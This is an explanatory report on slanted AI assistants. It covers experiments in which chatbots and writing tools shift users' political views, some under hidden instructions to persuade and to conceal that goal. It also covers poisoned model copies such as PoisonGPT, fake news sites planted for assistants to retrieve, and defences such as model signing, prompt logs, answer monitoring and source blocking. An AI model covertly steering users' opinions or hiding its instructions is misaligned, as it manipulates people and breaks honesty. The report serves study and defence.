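Just over half of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, and it seemed to influence them as much as it influenced those who didn't notice. This is only weak evidence that noticing a slant doesn't reduce its influence, because the groups were small and people who notice a slant may differ from people who don't. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the conversations.

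A writing tool can shift opinions without any conversation. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, 2026). Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools while an autocomplete tool suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's side than those of people who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect.

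In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the tool again moved towards its side, while unaided writers' opinions did not change. Most of the tool's users thought its suggestions were balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers did not measure whether the change lasted.

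An earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, one of the same researchers, had a similar result. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose tool favoured or opposed social media were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the tool.

### When a chatbot argues its case

The largest experiments had chatbots argue directly for a position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and took nine minutes on average. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Those who disagreed with the model at the start moved 15.2 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42%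 of the effect remained a month later.

The models were most persuasive when they supplied many facts, or apparent facts. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would move people an estimated 15.9 points, but 29.7% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The false claims do not seem to be the reason it was persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

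An actor doesn't need a large model to change people's views. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open-weight model with 8 billion weights and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the first model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of one version of GPT-4o.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but they changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

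*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive.

A chatbot that openly argues for one side throughout a conversation may still hide that it has instructions to do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) note in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that Hackenburg's most effective instruction told the model not to reveal its goal.

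All these experiments assigned people to discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that many people would choose to have a long political argument with an assistant outside a survey, and considered this perhaps the most important limit on their results.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and a phone version, and ran it on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in three US states by email, and 4,423 enrolled. After participants had used the assistant for about four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

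- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- Another 1,106 kept the unaltered assistant.
- The remaining 632 also kept the unaltered assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

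The covert assistant could mention basic income at most once per conversation, and only briefly. The researchers chose a subject on which persuasion should be easy, since few Americans have firm views on basic income and it connects to everyday questions about work and money. An AI company might also want to promote the policy.

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention of basic income, and only about 3.4% of the group's conversations mentioned it.

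The researchers combined the answers to three survey questions about basic income into an index. They measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group past about 14% of the others, while a shift of 0.034 moves them past about 1.4%.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
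|---|---|---|
| Shift on the index, in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on support for $1,500 a month, treated as a yes-or-no vote (95% interval) | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about basic income per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
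| Agreement that the assistant was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | +0.13 | +1.55 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passes the researchers' preregistered test, which counted only movement in the intended direction, but the interval around the estimate just touches zero. The seven weekly surveys showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of the open conversation, because the final survey came minutes after it, while many people in the covert group had last seen a mention of basic income days or weeks earlier. Among those who, in the 24 hours before the survey, had written something that could prompt a mention, the covert effect was 0.099. These people were not randomly chosen, so the figure is only suggestive.

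The researchers had also planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. It would have shown how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. If its effect of 0.36 faded as quickly as the effect in Hackenburg's follow-up, between 0.13 and 0.15 would remain after a month, which is about four times the covert effect instead of ten.

### Whether users noticed

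On five-point scales, the covert group agreed slightly more than the unaltered group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change.

The averages don't show how many people noticed, because a few very suspicious participants could produce the same average as many slightly uneasy ones. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so ordinary customers would probably notice less.

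Velez and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a company would risk losing customers if it persuaded covertly. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, and their actual use of the assistant did not fall. A company whose assistant is dominant, or built into a phone or social network, could probably tolerate users being 0.14 points less keen to continue.

### How much of the gap is due to reach

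One explanation for the small effect is that so many people never encountered the subject. If the assistant had no effect on them, the whole average effect came from the others:

effect per person reached = average effect / share of people reached = 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations.

Velez and colleagues made a stricter calculation that counted only conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. It did so with 51% of those who answered the final survey, and the effect per person was 0.068, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Some mentions were too hedged to count, particularly those against basic income.

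These figures suggest that even if the assistant had reached everyone, its effect would have been 0.06 or 0.07, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Overall, the open conversation was 10.6 times as effective. The assistant reached only 60% of people, which accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (1/0.60). The remaining factor of about 6 is the difference between seeing a mention and having a full argument. The covert mentions were short, and most came up in conversations about something else.

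More mentions of basic income did not produce a larger shift in opinion either. The researchers used each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would come up. The third of participants with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the lowest third averaged 0.78, but the first group's opinions shifted no further. This range is too narrow to show what twenty persuasive conversations would do.

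### What this means for ten million voters

If an assistant had ten million users who vote, and its owner covertly promoted one side of a ballot proposal, a shift of one percentage point would change 100,000 votes. The interval runs from 160,000 votes away from the owner's side to 370,000 toward it.

This calculation assumes that every user starts out on the other side or undecided. In the experiment, the assistant argued against each person's view, making the case for basic income to opponents and against it to supporters. An owner who promotes only one side also reaches people who already agree and so cannot switch to it. If half the users already agree, the estimate falls to 50,000 votes. Because each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, 50,000 switches could reverse a result only if the margin would otherwise have been below 100,000 votes.

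A close referendum can have a gap that small, so the experiment does not prove that covert persuasion is harmless. It also does not prove that an owner could deliver 50,000 votes, because the yes-or-no estimate is compatible with no effect and people may not vote the way they answer a survey. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side. An experiment of this kind would need about 37,000 respondents, more than 14 times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift.

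### Where the result may not hold

Velez and colleagues studied only basic income. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election, where people have firmer views. This seems right for a presidential race, but opinions on a local race or technical ballot measure may be as easy to influence as those on basic income, or easier. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), slanted search answers strongly affected opinions on ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. People who had already come across the system were harder to influence.

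Paying the participants probably made the assistant more persuasive. They earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so the assistant had more chances to persuade them than it would with casual users. But they had only four weeks to build trust in it, while some people have used ChatGPT for years. Participants who trusted the assistant more at the start showed a larger effect (0.060 compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

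The hidden instruction also did not call for false claims, but a less scrupulous owner might request them. Hackenburg's fabrication test suggests that false claims would not make general policy arguments more persuasive. The test provides little evidence about the effect of a specific lie, such as a false report, on the eve of an election, that a candidate has withdrawn.

The experiment ended before voting took place, and basic income was not the main issue in the campaign. But an election may not give assistants many more chances to influence people. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

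But a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. If each user had 80 conversations over eight weeks, and every conversation had a 0.51% chance of concerning the election, the share of users with at least one such conversation would be

1 − (1 − 0.0051)^80 = 34%.

The true share is probably lower, because some people ask about politics repeatedly while others never do. Those who ask repeatedly also tend to have firmer opinions.

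The most serious objection is that the experiment tested an assistant that raised a subject unprompted, whereas a slanted assistant can also give one-sided answers to users' questions. An earlier test on the same platform came closer to this. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which either emphasised the benefits for mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert mentions. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. An owner who left such instructions in place might sustain the effect, but only among people who continued to ask about the subject.

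Advice on what to choose may be even easier to slant. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. One book in five was secretly "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% with a chatbot that promoted those books. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its purpose, the figure fell to 40.7%, still about twice the rate expected by chance, and only 14.6% of those participants reported noticing any bias.

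Everyone here had asked the chatbot for a recommendation, so it could make one right away. Choosing a book matters much less than choosing a candidate, and few people start with a favourite among books they have never heard of. But an undecided voter who asks about an unfamiliar local race may be in a similar position.

The eight-week result therefore applies best when an owner uses the system prompt to make an assistant slip occasional arguments into unrelated conversations, as Grok did less subtly with "white genocide" in May 2025. It is less informative about one-sided answers to political questions, slanted sources, or a model trained to persuade.

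### Why warnings helped in some experiments

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people before they wrote that the tool was biased, and told others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the effect.

Later experiments with chatbots had better results. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two studies with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue made no clear difference.

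In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The stronger version of this message reduced ChatGPT's effect on participants' opinions by 28%.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two notices in chatbot conversations with 1,500 British adults. One only labelled the content as AI-generated. The other also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including which side it would argue and that it had to hide its goal.

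| Experiment | What people were told | What the AI did | Change in its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing tool is biased | Suggested one-sided phrases | No reduction |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books, marked "Sponsored" | Recommended books | Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, possibly by chance |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | The content is AI-generated | Argued for a policy | None detected (12.6 points without the label, 13.1 with it) |
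| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full notice | The same, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | Argued for a policy | Fell by half, to 6.3 points |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models may have instructions to persuade | Argued against the person's view | Fell by 48% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT is biased against your party | Corrected economic misconceptions | Fell by 28% |

One difference is whether the warning gave people new information. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI, but they may not have known it was trying to change their minds. The warnings that worked in conversations all gave people a reason to suspect the AI's motives.

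That cannot explain the writing experiment, where people also learned of the bias. More likely, a chatbot gives people something to argue with. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning led people to write more and dispute more of what the chatbot said, and people who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's full notice also reported more counterarguing. Autocomplete offers half a sentence while people are writing their own argument, and the resulting text feels like their own. This explanation is untested because no experiment has yet given the same warning to people using both kinds of tool.

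Some of the failures may also be less complete than they look. In the book experiment, the difference was 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. The warning may have had no effect, or it may have removed up to about 30% of the chatbot's influence, as much as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning did. Many people may have ignored both the labels and the warning. Participants who saw them averaged only 35% correct when asked afterwards which books the chatbot had favoured, with anyone who reported no bias counted as zero. Williams-Ceci's second experiment divided 1,097 people among several groups, so it could have missed a modest reduction.

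General knowledge of AI may help too, but the evidence is limited. Fisher and colleagues found slightly weaker effects among some people who said they knew more about AI than most. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training became less susceptible to persuasion by AI. The exercise also raised their scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who would resist persuasion.

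Even the best warnings left about half the effect in place, and all these experiments tested them in a single session. People may stop paying attention to a notice they see every day. Warnings can also reduce useful persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot was told to be truthful and corrected beliefs that most economists reject, so their warning made people slower to give up mistaken beliefs. The warning also lowered trust in AI chatbots generally, while Orchinik and Rand's more neutral one did not measurably lower it. A campaign could exploit this by telling voters that an accurate assistant is biased against their party.

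## What platforms and model providers can do

Warnings only partly protect readers, so a company does better to stop slanted answers before anyone reads them. The measures that help depend on how the slant reaches readers: (a) an owner slants its own assistant, (b) someone passes on an altered model or a customised assistant, (c) a campaign uses a model to write articles and posts, or (d) outsiders plant text for other people's assistants to pick up.

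| Measure | Route it blocks | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed models, verified publishers | (b) | Minutes per model | The publisher slanted the model itself |
| Records of training data and changes | (b), and (a) if auditors can see them | Record-keeping, loss of secrecy | The publisher lies or leaves something out |
| Tests before listing | (b) | A few dollars per model for each suspicion | Nobody tests the right trigger, or the maker changes the product later |
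| Two-person approval and a public log of prompts | (a), if an employee acts alone | Slower changes | The owner wants the slant |
| Source ranking and blocking | (d) | Staff time, lost small outlets | New sites and copies |
| Visible citations | (d), and partly (a) | Very little | Few people check them |
| Monitoring of answers | (a) and (d) | Hundreds of dollars a day | Slow changes, or the wrong questions |
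| Account bans | (c) | Investigators | The campaign runs its own model |

### What a signature proves

A company that downloads an open-weight model first needs to know that it has the right files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models. Signing and checking take five steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.
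2. It puts the hashes in one list, which can cover the weights, the settings and even the training data.
3. It signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
5. It checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the key belongs to the publisher the user expected.

A valid signature shows that a model's files come from the publisher who signed them and haven't been changed since. Checking the files against a signature from EleutherAI, which made GPT-J, would have exposed PoisonGPT, Mithril Security's edited copy of that model.

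Mithril could also have signed its altered copy with its own key, and the hashes would have matched. Google (2023) counts that as a success because the signature can be traced to whoever tampered with the model. But signing protects only users who know whose signature to expect. The software presented in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires users to enter the publisher's identity before checking a model. A user who copied that identity from Mithril's download page, which misspelt EleutherAI as "EleuterAI", could have seen a successful check.

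A valid signature is no evidence that a model is fair. Rozado could have signed RightWingGPT, and every check would have succeeded.

The software for signing a model is free, and a computer that hashes one gigabyte per second can process a 140-gigabyte model in less than two and a half minutes. Getting users to check the signature is harder.

### Who the publisher is, and what it did

Hugging Face users can choose to sign each change they upload, which puts a "Verified" badge beside it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that the author's name on an unsigned change is unreliable because the underlying software lets anyone submit a change under any name, including Elon Musk's. The badge shows that the change was signed with a key registered to the account, but not that the account belongs to the organisation it is named after, so the lookalike account "EleuterAI" could have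 earned one.

According to OpenAI's *Building and publishing a GPT*, the maker of a public custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions) may have to supply a name, a link to a web domain they have proved they control, or verified social media profiles. This makes it harder to impersonate a known newspaper, but it would not have stopped the fake International Burke Institute, which had its own domain.

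Knowing who published a model doesn't show what the publisher did to it. Google recommends also recording how the model was built, using SLSA, a format software companies already use. C2PA, a group that sets standards for tracing media files, covers similar records for models, training data and fine-tuning in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. CoSAI, an industry coalition, works towards tamper-proof records of this kind in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues still planned to add training data sources and other details to their format.

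A signed record can contain a lie, but it commits the publisher to one account. If a company signs the hash of its fine-tuning data when it releases a model and later gives an investigator a cleaned-up version, the hashes won't match. The company could sign the hash without publishing the data, which would remove much of the objection about trade secrets.

### The rules of model sites and app stores

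Hugging Face bans "intentionally deceptive" content, such as disinformation, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas, which tracks its wording in *Hugging Face Content Policy*, had recorded no change by October 2026. Hugging Face can remove a model or close its uploader's account. GitHub, which hosts code and some models, forbids false or deceptive content that is likely to harm the public or interfere with civic participation.

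Hugging Face depends on people to report slanted models because its automatic checks look for other problems. Its *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file at each upload, but a slanted model contains no malware. As the company's *Moderation* explains, a report opens a public discussion, which warns other users but also alerts the uploader. *Hugging Face*, a guide by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, mentions reports that users have uploaded models that can generate harmful material, although the company says it removes models that break its rules.

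When one site removes a model, users can still share it on another. When Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that imitate real people, its users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Civitai had recorded the hash of each model, so Hugging Face could in principle have recognised exact copies automatically. If sites exchanged lists of banned hashes, they could do this routinely, though a hash identifies only an unaltered file.

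App stores have more control because they review apps before listing them. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban false information and hidden features, and make developers responsible for any chatbot their app offers, even if it runs outside the app. Google Play's *AI-Generated Content* policy requires AI apps to prevent deceptive content and let users report offensive answers without leaving the app. Google also requires developers to describe accurately what their apps do. Its *Developer Program Policy* (2026) bars apps from denying well-documented tragedies, which seems to cover a chatbot with instructions like those Gab gave Arya about the Holocaust.

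OpenAI will retire custom GPTs in favour of plugins, according to its *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. The standard date is 11 December 2026, with some exceptions. Developers can also submit apps that run inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI reviews, according to *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. OpenAI forbids misleading designs and impersonation in those apps.

These rules are aimed at deception, and Apple says it supports "all points of view". They would allow a chatbot that openly calls itself conservative, as they should. A partisan chatbot that its maker presents as neutral can be challenged. An auditor who complains to a store should show that the chatbot's answers don't match its maker's description, which is easier than proving the answers false.

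### Testing before listing

Platform review often misses chatbots that break policy. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) describes a system that finds custom GPTs in bulk, sends them prompts based on OpenAI's usage policy and grades the replies automatically. The paper reports that chatbots that broke the policy stayed public despite OpenAI's review.

A store could test for slant in the same way. If producing and grading one answer costs a cent (a price assumed for illustration), telling a 5% rate of false claims from a 10% rate would take 860 questions and cost $8.60. Asking 430 questions about each of 40 possible triggers would cost $172. That is a trivial cost for an app with a million users, but not for every model on a site that accepts uploads from anyone. Such a site could test a model only once its downloads pass some threshold, or when the uploader describes it as a copy of a well-known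 one. If the site also hosts the original, it can compare the weights directly.

A test shows only how a product behaved on the day it was tested. The maker of a customised assistant can change its system prompt the day after approval, and the store may never see the new text. To catch such changes, stores would have to repeat the test at intervals without telling the maker when.

### Changing a system prompt safely

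A company that runs an assistant can require two people to approve each change to the system prompt. This works only if the software enforces it by rejecting any change that lacks both approvals. The rule would have stopped the May 2025 change that had Grok writing about "white genocide", if one employee really did make it alone.

A second reviewer might not have prevented the July incident, because some of the instructions behind it, such as the one to match a post's tone, look harmless. Approvers need to see the model's answers as well as the prompt text. Running 200 questions five times each under the old and new prompts produces 2,000 answers, which would cost $20 at a cent each.

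Copying prompts to a public page by hand, as xAI's staff did, leaves gaps. The software that deploys a prompt should publish it in the same step, with the time and the reason for the change. Companies will object that a public prompt helps people get around safety rules. They could keep the few lines that raise this concern private, but disclose that they exist and publish a hash of them so that an auditor could later confirm which text was in use.

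These measures can't stop an owner who wants a slanted model, because both approvers work for the owner. But they make slanting it riskier, since an order that two people must carry out has at least two witnesses, and a regulator could use a false public log as written evidence of deception.

### Watching the answers

A company can also ask its own assistant the same contested questions every hour and compare the answers with earlier ones, using a test like Kröger and Barkett's. Asking each of 200 questions five times an hour would produce 24,000 answers a day and cost $240 at a cent per answer.

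The alarm needs a strict threshold. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, 24 tests a day would produce more than one false alarm daily, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. At 0.1%, a false alarm would occur about every six weeks. The company should compare each batch with both the previous hour's batch and a fixed batch from months ago, because a slant introduced in small steps never causes a sudden jump.

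The questions must also resemble real use. Neutral questions in a fresh conversation might have shown nothing wrong with Grok in July 2025. Tests of a bot that replies in public need to include hostile threads.

### Choosing and showing sources

An operator's main tool against planted text is its choice of sources. Google's *Content policies* for news are a useful model: they exclude outlets that impersonate others or hide their ownership, main purpose or country of origin, and outlets that work together to mislead readers. An operator can apply such a rule without deciding whether each article is true, and the rule clearly covers CopyCop's fake local newspapers.

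Blocking always lags behind, because a campaign can keep opening new sites and other people's sites may copy its text. Ranking can reduce the damage from sites that nobody has identified yet. An assistant could treat identical articles as one source, give little weight to a domain registered last month, and tell the user when it finds no reliable source. The rule about new domains would also count against a new local newspaper, so the newspaper should be able to ask for a review.

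Displaying citations takes almost no effort and helps auditors more than ordinary users, who seldom follow them. Axios could see how much Truth Social's sources differed from Perplexity's only because both products displayed them. Citations do not show which pages the operator excluded, so an operator that blocks sites should also publish a list of them.

### Closing a campaign's accounts

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit election interference and mass-produced messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. In 2026 the company published two cases that show the evidence it uses to enforce such rules.

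OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Both wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese, asked for posts in English and used software that hides a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. The first group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It also uploaded its own work reports, including one on how to keep fake Facebook accounts active. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients.

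The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a site with comments, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI then linked the group to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. Accounts from both sets had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. The accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

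The August case was the Burke Institute. Its operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, and one asked for logos for a dozen Telegram channels and Russian summaries of their posts. On the institute's website, an article on Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light, and another on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. OpenAI also found traces of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not explain their role.

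OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases but did not publish how many. Without that number, or any estimate of how many similar accounts it missed, outsiders cannot judge how well the company detects campaigns.

OpenAI used the scale from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) to describe how far the campaigns spread. Nimmo designed it for comparing influence operations while they are still running.

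| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign of 15,000 tweets that died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese spam network |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
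| Four | Mainstream media | A fake Iranian story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | CopyCop's story about Zelensky's yachts |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

OpenAI put the June activity in Category One and the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. The June rating may be slightly too low, because OpenAI writes that the first group's material appeared on multiple platforms. By Nimmo's definitions, that would make it Category Two even if nobody else shared it.

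Nimmo designed the scale to measure how far content spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind, because outsiders cannot measure changes of opinion during a campaign. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale fails for operations that don't need a large audience, and cites a campaign Anthropic found in 2025 that used invented people to build relationships. The scale suits a slanted assistant even less. If an assistant gave ten million people slanted answers in private and nobody repeated them, it would fall in Category One.

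### What bans leave to other companies

A ban by a model provider ends only one use of one model, so the rest of an influence operation can continue. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared what it knew, but the institute's website stayed online and kept publishing. Brandt, who used to run the US government's centre on foreign influence, wants AI companies to publish such findings regularly, as social networks have learned to do. This would help most with campaigns that use several companies' products, because each company sees only part of the campaign.

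Providers also miss a lot of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that much suspicious activity falls in a "gray zone" because tasks such as translating a text or building a website could be innocent. Blocking all of it would hurt ordinary customers.

Account bans cannot stop a campaign that runs a downloaded model itself, as CopyCop does, because there is no account to close. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for "cyber special operations" favours locally run Chinese models, and could not say why the June groups used ChatGPT instead. Future campaigns may run their models locally.

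Detection then depends on the platforms where the posts appear. Whichever model wrote the posts, platforms can see when accounts were created, which ones act together and whether they share a login or a server. X appears to have suspended the accounts that attacked OpenAI, and to have done so without OpenAI's help. But platforms may be less willing to remove what they find. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) describes Meta moving from removing such content towards labelling it and letting users judge it. Labelling is a weak substitute for removal if such labels have as little effect as the one Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested.

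### One incident from report to correction

Suppose a voter tells a company at 9 a.m. on the Thursday before a local election that its assistant said Ana Ortiz, a candidate for mayor, had withdrawn. Ortiz is still running. The case and its numbers are invented.

Staff first save the conversation, the pages the assistant retrieved, and the versions of the model and system prompt in use, since any of these could change within the hour. Then they ask the same question 50 times in fresh conversations, and 31 of the answers repeat the claim. When they turn web search off, none do. The log also shows no recent change to the system prompt, so the claim almost certainly came from the web. The citations lead to a three-week-old site presented as a local newspaper and to four sites that copied its story.

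By 10 a.m. the company has blocked all five. Blocking alone would leave the assistant without a reliable source, so staff also have it answer questions about who is standing from the election office's official list. They repeat the test until 300 answers in a row are correct, which makes a true error rate above 1% unlikely. If the assistant had still made the claim with search off, and staff had found a new instruction in the log, they would have restored the old prompt and asked who changed it.

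Next they work out who saw the claim. The records contain 3,100 conversations in which the assistant retrieved one of the five pages. Staff check a random 200 and find the claim in 62%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so between 1,700 and 2,100 of the conversations probably included it. The company should still notify the users in all 3,100, because an unnecessary message does little harm, and Ortiz could lose the vote of someone who saw the claim and was never notified.

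The message should begin with the fact, "Ana Ortiz is still a candidate for mayor," then say that an earlier answer was wrong and link to the election office. With three days left, it has to go out by email or phone notification, since some people won't open the app before they vote. The company should also add the correction to the original conversation and delete the claim from the assistant's memory feature, or the assistant may repeat the error.

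The company will not be able to contact some people directly, such as those who used the assistant without an account or through another business's product. To reach them, it can show a correction above every answer about the race until the polls close, send the text to its business customers, and inform the election office and the local press. If the assistant also replies in public, as Grok does, it should post the correction under each wrong reply. The company should also send the addresses of the five sites to the companies that run other assistants and search engines the same day.

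This kind of correction has a good chance of working because it replaces a false claim with a true one. The effect of slanted arguments is harder to undo, as the failure of Williams-Ceci's after-the-fact warning suggests, so finding them quickly matters more than the wording of the apology.

### Whether the rules are a slant of their own

Critics object that a company that blocks sources is doing what Truth Social's search tool appeared to do when it relied on Fox News. They are partly right, because the tools are the same and an owner who wants a slant could call the blocking a fight against disinformation.

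This concern applies most to rules about content. GitHub forbids a "distorted view of reality", and people who disagree about politics will disagree about what that covers. Apple's guidelines use a judge's line about obscenity, "I'll know it when I see it", which gives developers little basis for disputing a decision. OpenAI's June case raises the same concern, because the company was judging a campaign against the data centres its business needs. The campaign's posts linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices. OpenAI based the ban on the operators hiding who they were, a reason that would be equally valid if everything they wrote about electricity were true.

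Rules about conduct, such as impersonation, hidden ownership or copied text, are easier to defend because anyone can check whether a site broke them. They can still affect one political side more than the other if its supporters break them more often or the company checks that side more closely. The company can measure the effect by asking its assistant the same political questions with and without the block list, and it can publish the difference.

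An operator that blocks no sites still chooses between sources, because an assistant that reads ten pages out of thousands has already ranked them. Without a rule against deceptive sites, that ranking favours whoever publishes most, which on an obscure subject may be the Pravda network. A better policy is to block sites for deceptive conduct but not for disputed opinions, and to publish a list of blocked sites with the reason for each and a way to appeal. Critics can then challenge the blocking of a particular site.

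## What regulators can do

A company's staff cannot reliably stop it from slanting its own assistant, so that job falls to regulators and courts. China requires language models to have a slant. No law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom bans a slanted model as such, so regulators there have to use rules that cover the model, the product built on it, the content it writes or the sponsor behind it.

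Three cases show what each rule covers. In the first, the owner of a popular assistant secretly instructs it to favour one party. In the second, a foreign state runs a downloaded model on its own server and publishes the output through fake news sites, as CopyCop does. In the third, someone alters an open-weight model and uploads it under a name similar to the original's, as Mithril did with PoisonGPT.

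### Rules for the model

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on these models information about them, and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the company must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation among these risks.

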